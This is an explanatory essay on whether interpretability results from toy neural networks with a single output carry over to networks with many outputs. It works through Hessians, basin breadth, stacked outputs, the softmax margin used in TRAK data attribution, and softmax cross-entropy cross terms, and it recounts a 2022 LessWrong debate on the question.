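# Toy models with a single output in interpretability, and whether their results hold for networks with many outputs

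## What a scalar-output toy model is, and how the dispute over it began

A toy model is a neural network small enough for a person to work out in detail what it computes and why. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's outputs from its inner workings, try out ideas on toy models first because the networks they ultimately care about, such as language models with billions of parameters, are too large to analyze completely. Some toy models return a single number for each input, whereas language models and image classifiers return many. In 2022, Spencer Becker-Kahn and Lucius Bushnaq disagreed about whether mathematics for networks with one output still holds for networks with many, in the comments under an essay that Bushnaq had co-written.

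Researchers build toy models for different reasons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data, so they knew beforehand which features (properties of the input) the networks had to represent. This let them demonstrate superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and which had previously only been conjectured. They also warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, in January 2026, more as practice for understanding larger models. ARC argues that nobody will fully understand a model with billions of parameters until it is pretty easy to fully understand one with a few hundred. For either purpose, a result from a toy model is useful elsewhere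 only if it does not depend on the simplifications that made the toy easy to study, and having one output is one of those simplifications.

### The terms, on one small network

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and usually applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the weights and constants called biases. The neurons in the final layer produce the network's outputs.

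Take a network whose earlier layers turn the input x into two numbers, x itself and cos(x), and whose final layer has one neuron. Its output is

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x)

with three parameters θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂. It returns one number per input, so its output is a scalar. Now add a second neuron to the final layer, with three parameters of its own. The network returns two numbers per input, and its output is a vector.

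Suppose the second network decides between two classes, say cats and dogs. Its two raw outputs are called logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

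A loss measures how far the outputs are from what they should be. Squared error adds up the squared differences between outputs and targets, so an output of 3 with a target of 2.5 gives a loss of 0.25. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. With the probabilities above, cross-entropy is about 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is.

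The gradient of an output lists how fast that output changes as each parameter changes. For the one-output network it is (1, x, cos(x)). Researchers in this debate call it the behavioural gradient, to keep it apart from the gradient of the loss. The two-output network has six parameters and two such lists, which together form a table called the Jacobian:

| | θ₀ | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | θ₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
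| first output | 1 | x | cos(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x | cos(x) |

The zeros appear because the two final neurons share no parameters here. If the earlier layers also had parameters, both outputs would generally depend on them, so the columns for those parameters would have nonzero entries in both rows.

The Hessian of the loss is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and it measures curvature. Suppose the one-output network perfectly fits two training inputs, 0 and π. Raising θ₀ by 1, lowering θ₁ by 2/π and lowering θ₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged at both inputs. The loss also stays the same, so it has no curvature in that direction. Changing θ₁ alone changes the output at π and raises the loss. The region of low loss around a minimum is called its basin, which is broad where the curvature is small.

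### Toy models with one output

The function above comes from *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, which McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq posted on the forum LessWrong on 27 August 2022. They wanted to know why some minima are broader than others. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the parameters step by step towards lower loss and probably finds broad basins more easily than narrow ones. Some researchers also suspected that networks in broad basins perform better on new data. McDougall and colleagues argued that, for a network with perfect loss, breadth depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are. A feature here is a function of the input that the network computes, and in their example the features are the entries of the gradient, namely the constant, x and cos(x). They worked the example out on paper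 and had not yet run the experiments they proposed to test the idea.

Their essay built on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, May 2022). Hebbar considered a network with more parameters than training examples, trained to predict quantities (a regression task) with "1-dimensional labels". Each example fixes the output on one input and so normally removes one dimension from the set of parameter settings that behave alike on the training data. With n parameters and k examples, at least n − k dimensions remain, apart from rare exceptions. The three-parameter network above, with its two training inputs, has one such dimension left. More can remain if the behavioural gradients for different inputs are linearly dependent, which Hebbar thought usually happens when the network discards information that distinguishes those inputs.

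That count depends on each example having a single label, because an example with ten outputs would impose up to ten conditions instead of one. The theory's predictions also had a problem unrelated to the number of outputs. In networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, Hebbar found that the number of remaining dimensions did little to predict which solution training would reach.

The third model comes from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which studies why individual neurons often respond to several unrelated features. The target is a weighted sum of squared inputs, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results and a bias to produce a single number. The loss is the squared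 error between that number and y, which the paper explicitly describes as a scalar. One test case has six features and three neurons, so the network must leave features out or have them share neurons.

Studying a network with a single output was an ordinary choice. *Hessian and Curvatures in Machine Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the geometry of the loss, also begins with a network that returns one real number, which simplifies the notation.

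### Toy models with many outputs, and language models

The main toy model of Elhage and colleagues has as many outputs as inputs. It compresses a list of n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the whole list. In one experiment n was 20 and m was 5, and in another they were 80 and 20. The loss is squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. This model is the obvious counterpart to the quadratic model, but the two differ in more than the number of outputs. Scherlis and colleagues say the key difference is that Elhage and colleagues' model is about how a network compresses and recovers data, while theirs is about how a few neurons can do the computation of many. The two models also use different activation functions, so if their results disagree, the number of outputs is only one possible cause.

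AlgZoo's networks produce their answers more like a language model does. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and fall into four families by task. ARC has spent the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These recurrent networks read the sequence one number at a time, updating a hidden state as they go. For a sequence of n numbers, the network returns n logits, one for each position, and is trained with softmax cross-entropy.

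The smallest network that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and two logits. ARC subtracted one logit from the other and studied the difference, which is a single function of the two inputs. With two classes, this difference determines which class the network predicts and with what probability, so the subtraction loses nothing relevant to the answer. By examining the function's few linear pieces, ARC worked out from the parameters alone that the network should err about once in 13,000 sequences, which is very close to the measured rate.

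Ten logits have nine independent differences, so a single subtraction can no longer reduce the output to one number. ARC's network for sequences of ten numbers has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers identified several of its neurons, including one that approximately tracks the largest number so far, and built a version by hand that reaches 99%. They still could not derive the trained network's accuracy from its parameters as efficiently as one can estimate it by random sampling. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still described models of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully. This difficulty should not be attributed to the ten outputs, because the larger network also has eight times as many hidden neurons and reads a sequence five times as long. ARC attributes it to the number of linear pieces, which grows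 exponentially with depth.

A language model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of one. To generate each token, the model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, then uses softmax to turn the resulting logits into probabilities over the vocabulary (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026, *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*). Vocabularies used to have around 32,000 entries and have since grown considerably. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 196,608 for Upstage's Solar Open.

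| Model | Outputs per input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, cosine example | 1 | unspecified |
| Hebbar, regression | 1 | squared error |
| Scherlis and colleagues, quadratic model | 1 | squared error |
| Elhage and colleagues, compression model | as many as inputs, e.g. 20 or 80 | weighted squared error |
| ARC, second-largest number | 2, 3 or 10 in the cases discussed | softmax cross-entropy |
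| gpt-oss, a language model | 200,019 | softmax cross-entropy |

In the table, the loss changes along with the number of outputs, so part of the 2022 argument that seems to be about outputs is actually about losses.

### The exchange of 2022

Becker-Kahn had already raised a related point in the comments on Hebbar's essay. He worked out the Hessian for a general loss and found that Hebbar's result relied on a special property of squared error, so he suggested that Hebbar state squared error as an assumption. He also doubted that a few standard facts about smooth functions could yield a surprising conclusion about deep learning.

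When McDougall and colleagues published their essay, Becker-Kahn, writing as carboniferous_umbraculum, repeated the objection in a sharper form. He wrote that the function a network computes should in general have a vector output, yet the essay treated it as a scalar without comment. With one output, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that output is a single number, which factors out of the rest of the calculation. With p outputs, it is a p-by-p matrix that sits between two copies of the Jacobian. The essay relied on a table of products between features, which appears only if this matrix is a multiple of the identity, as it is for squared error. Becker-Kahn also objected that "feature" seemed to mean no more than an entry of the Jacobian, in an example that was unusually simple because its output was linear in the parameters.

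Bushnaq agreed that the example had a scalar output but thought this made little difference. He replied that the mathematics should stay the same and one would just get "higher dimensional tensors instead of matrices". (A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices, where a matrix has two.) He conceded that a loss depending explicitly on the parameters would behave differently, but added that standard losses do not. This missed the objection, because Becker-Kahn had asked how the loss depends on the outputs, and a loss can couple two outputs without depending explicitly on any parameter.

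Becker-Kahn tried again, writing that the essay did not explain that the output was a scalar, and that a network with a single neuron in its final layer "is not the norm". "More importantly", he wrote, the mathematics changes when the output is a vector and the loss is unspecified, because the second derivative of the loss can no longer be factored out.

Bushnaq answered "Fair enough" to the first complaint and said that he should probably add a footnote. The essay now has one, in which McDougall and colleagues say that they assume a scalar "to make the math a little less complicated", and that the formalism should hold for other types of output too. The footnote gives the missing explanation, but it also repeats the claim that Becker-Kahn had disputed and includes no calculation to support it.

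Bushnaq answered the second complaint by asking whether any losses in practical use have cross terms, which are second derivatives that involve two different outputs (the off-diagonal entries of the p-by-p matrix). Without them, he argued, the loss merely gives the features of some outputs more weight than those of others. Errors in the more heavily weighted outputs then increase the loss more, as one would expect, and the rest of the account still holds. He also defended the cosine example, arguing that if many layers gradually build up an approximation of cos(x), it still enters the behavioural gradient as cos(x).

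Becker-Kahn then conceded the point about the loss, saying it "isn't as important as I first thought it might be", and the thread on this subject ends there. He did not say that the mathematics is the same for one output and for many, or withdraw his doubts about the definition of a feature. Neither man wrote out the second derivatives of a particular loss or gave the answer to Bushnaq's question, which is that softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, does have cross terms.

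### Two questions in one argument

The exchange mixed the question of whether networks usually have one output with the question of whether a proof's result depends on there being only one. A single output is not typical of the networks that interpretability researchers most want to understand, as the figure of 200,019 shows, and Bushnaq never claimed otherwise. But a result from a single-output model can still carry over to language models, and a model with many outputs can mislead for other reasons, such as synthetic data or an unusual loss.

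The answer may also differ from result to result. Interest in basins has faded since 2022, and *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* looks back on it as something that "mostly stopped being fashionable". But the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues concerns superposition and uses the same simplification, so the question does not disappear along with the theory that prompted it. Going from one output to many could make a difference at four points:

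- the loss, if its second derivatives tie different outputs together;
- the decomposition of the network, if a description that fits into a matrix for one output needs a larger tensor for several;
- superposition, if the pressure on features to share neurons depends on how many outputs have to use them;
- training, since outputs that share hidden neurons also share the parameters behind them, and an adjustment that helps one output may harm another.

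## The case that one output is a harmless simplification

Bushnaq offered no calculation for his claim that the mathematics stays the same with many outputs, but there is a good case for it. The scalar result takes a few lines of calculus that do not depend on what the output means or how the network is built. The same calculus therefore applies to a network with K outputs if we can rewrite the network as a scalar function or as a longer list of scalar observations. There are at least three ways to do this, and each has a drawback.

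### The result for one output

Let f(x) be the network's single output on input x, y(x) the target, and θ₀, θ₁ and so on the parameters. With half the squared error as the loss,

L = ½ Σₓ (f(x) − y(x))²

where the sum runs over the training inputs. The derivative with respect to one parameter θᵢ is

∂L/∂θᵢ = Σₓ (f(x) − y(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ

Differentiating again, with respect to θⱼ, gives two terms by the product rule:

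∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = Σₓ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ + Σₓ (f(x) − y(x)) · ∂²f(x)/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

The second term contains the error on each input. At a perfect fit every error is zero, so this term vanishes, however complicated the network may be. Writing ∇f(x) for the behavioural gradient as a column of numbers, the Hessian is then

H = Σₓ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

Each product in this sum is a square matrix whose entries are the pairwise products of the gradient's entries. If the loss omits the factor of 1/2, the sum is multiplied by 2, as in the short version of Hebbar's essay (2022).

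The derivation requires a perfect fit, not just a minimum. Hebbar pointed out in his comments that at an ordinary minimum, the individual errors can be nonzero because their effects on the parameters cancel across inputs. McDougall and colleagues say in a footnote that they are unsure what happens when the second term does not vanish.

Each entry of H is the product of two derivatives, summed over the training inputs. If the derivatives are the network's features, as in their essay, the entry is the inner product of two features over the data. It is zero if the features are orthogonal, meaning they do not overlap on these inputs. The diagonal entries are the squared sizes of the features.

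Take the network from the previous section, f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), and suppose that it perfectly fits three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1. Its gradients are (1, −1, 0.54), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0.54). Adding up the three products gives this Hessian:

| | constant | x | cos(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 3 | 0 | 2.08 |
| x | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| cos(x) | 2.08 | 0 | 1.58 |

The feature x is orthogonal to the constant and to cos(x), because its products with them at −1 and 1 cancel. The constant and cos(x) overlap heavily, since cos(x) varies only between 0.54 and 1 on these inputs.

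The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of H determine the breadth of the basin. The eigenvectors are the directions in parameter space that H stretches without turning, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches them. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λt².

| Eigenvalue | Change in (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂) per unit of distance | Distance that raises the loss by 0.01 |
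|---|---|---|
| 4.49 | (0.81, 0, 0.58) | 0.07 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | (0.58, 0, −0.81) | 0.46 |

In the direction with eigenvalue 4.49, θ₀ and θ₂ rise together, so the output rises on every input and the loss climbs quickly. The direction with eigenvalue 2 involves θ₁ alone, because x shares nothing with the other features. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.09, θ₀ rises while θ₂ falls, and the two changes nearly cancel. Moving one unit in this direction changes the three outputs by only 0.14, −0.23 and 0.14. The basin is about seven times as wide in this direction as in its narrowest.

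If we remove the input 0, the constant and cos(x) differ only by a factor of 0.54 on the two inputs that are left. They are now effectively one feature, the smallest eigenvalue drops to exactly zero, and the basin becomes a valley with a flat floor. This is the essay's thesis in miniature, with three parameters but only two independent features. (The essay's own expansion of the loss leaves out the factor ½, which changes every width in the same proportion and leaves the comparison intact.)

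With a loss other than squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output usually varies from one input to the next, even when there is only one output. McDougall and colleagues put this derivative in front of the sum as a common factor, but when it varies, it has to go inside the sum as a weight on each input. If all the weights are positive, the number of flat directions stays the same and only the widths change. Such weights are therefore not a problem specific to networks with many outputs.

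### Stacking the outputs

Hebbar gave the most direct answer to the question of many outputs in reply to Becker-Kahn, a few months before the exchange with Bushnaq. He proposed to treat the network's behaviour as the "flattened concatenation of outputs", a single long list. Two outputs on three inputs make a list of six numbers. Squared error adds up the six squared errors without regard to which of them share an input, so the derivation above applies to the list line by line:

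H = Σₓ Σₖ ∇fₖ(x) ∇fₖ(x)ᵀ

Here fₖ is the k-th output. A network with K outputs and D training inputs behaves like a scalar network with K·D observations.

Suppose that the cosine network gets a second output that reuses one of its parameters, f₂(x) = θ₂x. The six observations have these gradients:

| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | first | (1, −1, 0.54) |
| 0 | first | (1, 0, 1) |
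| 1 | first | (1, 1, 0.54) |
| −1 | second | (0, 0, −1) |
| 0 | second | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | second | (0, 0, 1) |

The rows for the first output contribute the matrix we already have. The rows for the second output add 2 to its bottom right entry, raising it to 3.58, and the eigenvalues become about 5.39, 2 and 1.19. The broad direction has almost disappeared, because θ₀ can compensate for a change in θ₂ in the first output but not in the second. So the second output changes the basin, and the scalar formula gives the size of the change. If the second output had three parameters of its own instead, H would consist of two separate copies of the original matrix, and each original eigenvalue would occur twice.

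Stacking also works when some outputs matter more than others. Multiplying the squared error on output k by a positive weight wₖ is the same as multiplying that output and its target by √wₖ and using ordinary squared error. In this sense, Bushnaq was right that a loss without cross terms only gives some features extra size. Hebbar noted that the Hessian and the table of gradients have the same rank, meaning the same number of independent directions, as long as the loss is a sum of functions that each depend on one component of the behaviour.

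This only works if the loss is such a sum. Hebbar listed squared error, binary cross-entropy (which scores every output as a separate yes-or-no question) and cross-entropy computed from probabilities as qualifying losses. Softmax and cross-entropy applied to raw logits do not qualify, because softmax makes each probability depend on all the logits. He thought one could "easily fix that" by treating the probabilities, instead of the logits, as the network's outputs.

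The fix works when the targets are themselves probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and the network matches them exactly, a condition that Hebbar did not spell out. Cross-entropy is a sum over the probabilities, with no cross terms. Its first derivatives all equal −1 in this case, rather than 0 as for squared error, but the terms they multiply cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. With ordinary labels, the target for the correct class is exactly 1, which softmax reaches only if the logits differ by an infinite amount, so the perfect fit that the derivation starts from never occurs. Hebbar acknowledged that classification tasks can have solutions at infinity, and wrote that he had mostly ignored them and kept to regression. Counting probabilities as outputs also makes the softmax part of the network, so the gradient of any one probability depends on all the logits.

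Stacking also lowers the number of flat directions that his count guarantees for n parameters, from n − D to n − K·D. For a model with a billion parameters and 200,000 outputs, the count would guarantee no flat directions beyond about 5,000 tokens. The formula for H still holds because it does not need spare parameters, but the part of the theory that assumes more parameters than observations applies to far fewer networks when K is large.

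### Treating the output's index as an input

A network with K outputs can also be written as a scalar function without stacking. The function g(x, k) = fₖ(x) takes an input x and an output number k, and returns the kth output on x. In the two-output example, g(1, 2) is the second output on the input 1. Since g has one output, any theorem about scalar functions on an arbitrary set of inputs applies to it.

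Kernel methods have long treated a function with several outputs as a function with one output, by making the choice of output part of the input. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the output for a new input from the known outputs for similar ones. The review *Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions* (2011) indexes the entries of the kernel by a pair of outputs as well as a pair of inputs, and puts all the outputs into one column. *Kernel Methods for Surrogate Modeling* (2019) likewise builds a matrix with nq rows and nq columns for n points with q outputs each, so every combination of a point and an output has its own row.

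Behavioural gradients give a kernel of this kind, in which the similarity between (x, k) and (x′, k′) is the inner product of ∇fₖ(x) and ∇fₖ′(x′). In the two-output example, the similarity between the first and second outputs at x = 1 is 0.54, because both depend on θ₂. It would be zero if the outputs had separate parameters. The full 6 × 6 matrix of similarities has eigenvalues 5.39, 2, 1.19 and three zeros. The nonzero ones are also the eigenvalues of H. The two matrices always have the same nonzero eigenvalues, because both are products of the same gradients, multiplied in a different order. The basin's widths can therefore be calculated from the similarities between input–output pairs.

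The notation does not specify how the outputs are related, so the modeler has to choose that separately. A simple choice is to multiply an ordinary kernel on x by a fixed q-by-q matrix B that holds the similarities between outputs. If B is the identity matrix, the outputs are unrelated, which is the case that networks approach as their hidden layers become infinitely wide. The position paper *Quantum Kernel Machines Should Move Beyond Scalar-Valued Kernels to Realize Their Potential* (2025) argues that scalar-valued kernels are "not rich enough" to learn nonlinear functions with complex outputs. That criticism is fair for a kernel that compares only x with x′, but a kernel on pairs (x, k) contains as much information as a matrix-valued one if it includes the relations between outputs.

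A second drawback matters more for toy models. The extra input k selects a row of weights in the final layer, and an ordinary scalar network has no input that does this. A theorem that holds for every smooth scalar function also holds for g, but a result about one particular scalar architecture may not. For example, the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues adds up its neurons' outputs in a single fixed way, and writing the outputs as g(x, k) doesn't show what would happen if K different sums had to use the same neurons. The loss is also a problem, because squared error is a sum over pairs (x, k), while softmax cross-entropy for any one output depends on all the values from g(x, 1) to g(x, K).

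### The margin of the correct class

For classification with labels there is a way around the softmax. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class and define the margin

m = log(p / (1 − p))

which is the log-odds of the correct class against all the others combined. Then exp(−m) = (1 − p)/p, so 1 + exp(−m) = 1/p, and taking logarithms gives

log(1 + exp(−m)) = −log p

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy, and the left-hand side is the loss of a binary classifier with one output m. The two are exactly equal for any number of classes. For example, if the logits are 2, 0 and 0 and the first class is correct, p is about 0.79, m is about 1.31, and both formulas give a loss of about 0.24. So even in a classifier with 1,000 logits, a single number determines the loss on each labelled example.

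*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) bases a data-attribution method on this identity. Data attribution traces a model's prediction back to the training examples responsible for it, and a good attribution predicts how the output would change if the model were retrained without some of them. A standard formula estimates the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum of the inputs through a curve to get the probability of "yes". To apply this formula to neural networks with many classes, *TRAK* uses the margin to turn the whole task into one logistic regression, which works because every example comes with a label, even at test time. Earlier researchers had split a problem with c classes into c² binary problems, which would mean a million problems for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

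TRAK first replaces the margin by its linear approximation around the trained parameters, so that the margin's gradient on each example plays the part of that example's inputs in a logistic regression. It then compresses the gradients by a random projection, which roughly preserves their inner products. With φ(z) for the compressed gradient of the example under study, and Φ for the matrix whose rows are those of the training examples, the scores from one model are

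φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where Q weights each training example by 1 − p, its probability of being wrong. Finally, TRAK averages over several trained models and sets small scores to zero. The matrix ΦᵀΦ is the sum over training examples of each gradient times its transpose, which is the scalar Hessian from the start of this section with margins in place of outputs. So the same formula that McDougall and colleagues derived for one output does practical work in networks with a thousand.

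On image classifiers and a language model, Park and colleagues found that TRAK matched the accuracy of attribution methods that train thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. They also fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter language model on short texts and used TRAK to look for the texts from which it had learned particular facts. Retraining without the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 12% for retraining without the texts that state them. These comparisons support the method as a whole, but they do not isolate the contribution of the margin, because TRAK differs from the other methods in several ways.

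The exact identity also holds for only one label at a time. The language model in this experiment fills in several missing tokens, each of which is a classification over the whole vocabulary, and Park and colleagues add up the margins. They do the same for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, which has one margin for finding the caption and one for finding the image. They write that this again reduces the problem to logistic regression, but the sum of the margins doesn't determine the total loss. Margins of 0 and 0 have the same sum as margins of 3 and −3, but the first pair gives a total loss of about 1.39 and the second about 3.10.

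Later work still uses the margin but ties it less closely to cross-entropy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the gradient of cross-entropy is (1 − p) times the gradient of −m. If the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore only a hundredth the size of the margin gradient, even if that token contains the fact a researcher is trying to trace. The margin's gradient with respect to the logits has a length between 1 and √2, regardless of the model's confidence or the vocabulary size.

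Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In one setting, with as many misleading documents as real ones, a simple method that compares gradients recovered 1% of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35% with the margin. With the margin and each document scored by its ten highest-scoring tokens, it recovered all of them. They then removed the weights Q from TRAK, leaving pure margins, and tested it on the fact-tracing benchmark that Park and colleagues had used. When the largest number of documents was removed before retraining, accuracy dropped by 40% without Q, compared with 8% with it. Park and colleagues had chosen the margin because it reproduces cross-entropy exactly, and Q is the part of the formula that links the two. If TRAK does better without Q, the margin's usefulness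 for attribution cannot come mainly from its exact relation to cross-entropy.

Attribution needs a scalar, but it doesn't have to be the margin, and other researchers have used alternatives. To save time, *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) records gradients during the backward pass of training, which ordinarily computes gradients of the loss. For a single label, dividing by 1 − p would turn such a gradient into a margin gradient, but a document's gradient already mixes the contributions of many tokens. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, have no correct class and therefore no margin. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies TRAK to them with the training loss as the scalar, while a variant, D-TRAK, uses the squared length of the network's noise prediction.

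The margin's own price becomes visible when we write it in terms of the logits. With z for the logit of the correct class and z₁, z₂ and so on for those of its rivals,

m = z − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

With two classes, this margin is the difference between the two logits. With more, it still depends on the logits of all the wrong classes, but through a nonlinear function. Logits of 2, 0.64 and −2.30 give the same margin as logits of 2, 0 and 0, although in the first case one wrong class is about 19 times as probable as the other. The loss on this example is the same in both cases, but a change in the parameters can have different effects.

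The hidden logits are a problem when a method treats the margin as linear. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) showed that linearisation can introduce errors as large as the influences TRAK estimates. The exact ranking of training examples is then unreliable, although very influential examples can still be distinguished from weak ones. The proofs are for models that return one real number from the input alone, mainly with fewer parameters than training examples. They do not isolate the curvature that comes from combining many logits into one margin.

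The margin's curvature remains even if every logit is a linear function of the parameters, and a better fit does not make it negligible. In the Hessian of the loss, the product of margin gradients has weight p(1 − p) and the margin's curvature has a weight of size 1 − p, so both weights shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1. With squared error, only the curvature term disappears at a perfect fit.

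Suppose again that the correct class has a logit of 2 and its two rivals have logits of 0, and that a change in the parameters raises one rival's logit by 2 and lowers the other's by 2. To first order the two changes cancel, so the linearised margin stays at 1.31 and the predicted probability of the correct class stays at 0.79. The true margin falls to about −0.02, and the true probability to 0.50.

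## The case that many outputs change the mathematics

Stacking the outputs is enough for squared error, and the margin is enough for the loss on one labelled example. But Becker-Kahn's objection concerned the general case, with any number of outputs and any smooth loss.

### A matrix between two Jacobians

Let l be the loss on one input, as a function of the network's K outputs. Let J(x) be the Jacobian on input x, and let M(x) be the K-by-K matrix of second derivatives of l with respect to the outputs. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the total loss is

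H = Σₓ J(x)ᵀ M(x) J(x) + Σₓ Σₖ ∂l/∂fₖ(x) · ∇²fₖ(x)

Optimization researchers call the first part the Gauss-Newton term. The other part, here the error term, vanishes at a perfect fit, as it did for one output. The Gauss-Newton term then gives the whole Hessian, and its entry for the parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is

Σₓ Σₖ Σₖ′ ∂fₖ(x)/∂θᵢ · Mₖₖ′(x) · ∂fₖ′(x)/∂θⱼ

When k and k′ differ, this multiplies the effect of one parameter on one output by the effect of another parameter on a different output. With half the squared error, M is the identity matrix, so these products drop out and leave the stacked formula. They also drop out if M is diagonal with unequal entries, which is the case Bushnaq meant when he wrote about giving some outputs more weight. If M has nonzero entries off the diagonal, two features can overlap without affecting the same output.

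The extra outputs change the entries of H, but it stays a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, because the sums over k and k′ remove the extra indices. Bushnaq had expected tensors in place of matrices.

### How many flat directions remain

A week after McDougall and colleagues posted their essay, Becker-Kahn wrote a note that gave the calculations in this debate a common framework. Like Hebbar, he stacked the K outputs on D training inputs into one list of K·D numbers. If the Jacobian of this list has full rank at some parameter setting, all K·D gradients are linearly independent there. The submersion theorem then implies that the nearby settings with the same outputs on the training inputs form a smooth set of N − K·D dimensions, where N is the number of parameters. For a network with one output, the set has N − D dimensions.

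The theorem is useful only if N is greater than K·D, and Becker-Kahn pointed out that it often isn't. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a single output has 88,701 parameters, so matching its behaviour on every training image leaves 28,701 dimensions in which the parameters can vary, if the gradients are independent. With ten outputs, one for each digit, the network has 89,610 parameters but 600,000 conditions to satisfy, so the theorem is no longer useful.

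For networks with too few parameters, Becker-Kahn suggested instead viewing the possible networks as an N-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of all possible behaviours. He did not expect this change of perspective alone to lead to much progress.

He also warned against reading too much into a low rank. The problem arises even in a one-output network that multiplies its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂, so that its output on the input 1 is θ₁θ₂. The parameter settings that give output 0 form a cross along the two coordinate axes. The gradient is zero at the center of the cross, which could suggest two flat dimensions, but the output stays at 0 only along the axes. Hebbar had acknowledged in a footnote to *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that a low rank permits extra dimensions without guaranteeing them.

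### The cross terms of softmax

Softmax with cross-entropy is the practical loss with cross terms that Bushnaq had asked about. The derivative of this loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and yₖ is the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Raising logit k slightly increases pₖ at a rate of pₖ(1 − pₖ) and lowers the probability of every other class k′ at a rate of pₖpₖ′. In matrix form,

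M = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The targets have dropped out, so M depends only on what the network predicts. For three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is

| | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit 1 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Logit 2 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Logit 3 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

Now take two features that both have an activation of 1 on this input. One adds θ₁ to the first logit and the other adds θ₂ to the second, so their gradients, listed by logit, are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Under squared error, their inner product is zero, so they are orthogonal. Under cross-entropy, it is −0.14. Dividing this by the features' sizes, √0.21 and √0.16, gives a cosine of about −0.76, where −1 would mean that the features are exact opposites.

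The overlap changes the shape of the basin. Suppose the true probabilities are also 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so that the network is at a minimum. Raising both θ₁ and θ₂ by 0.1 increases the loss by about 0.0004, because the first two classes keep their ratio and take only a little probability from the third. Raising θ₁ by 0.1 and lowering θ₂ by 0.1 increases the loss by about 0.003, about seven times as much. If the loss were half the squared error, each change would increase it by 0.01.

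A feature that adds the same amount to all three logits has the gradient (1, 1, 1). Each row of M sums to zero, so this feature has no curvature and does not overlap with any other. Under squared error, its squared size would be 3. In the MNIST network with ten outputs, each of the 100 neurons in the last hidden layer can add the same amount to all ten logits, and so can the biases. This gives at least 101 flat directions whatever the training data. McDougall and colleagues attribute flat directions to a shortage of independent features, but these directions are flat even if the features behind them are independent as functions of the input.

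Bushnaq's view that the loss only weights the features can still be defended for each input separately. M has no negative eigenvalues, so it can be factored as BᵀB, and the Gauss-Newton term becomes Σₓ (BJ)ᵀ(BJ). This is the stacked formula again, with mixtures of the old outputs as the new outputs. In the example, M has eigenvalues of about 0.33, 0.13 and 0, which act as weights on three mixtures of logits, and the 0 belongs to the sum of the logits. But the mixtures depend on the predicted probabilities, so they change from one input to the next, and in general no single choice of new outputs removes the cross terms for the whole dataset.

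### Probabilities as outputs

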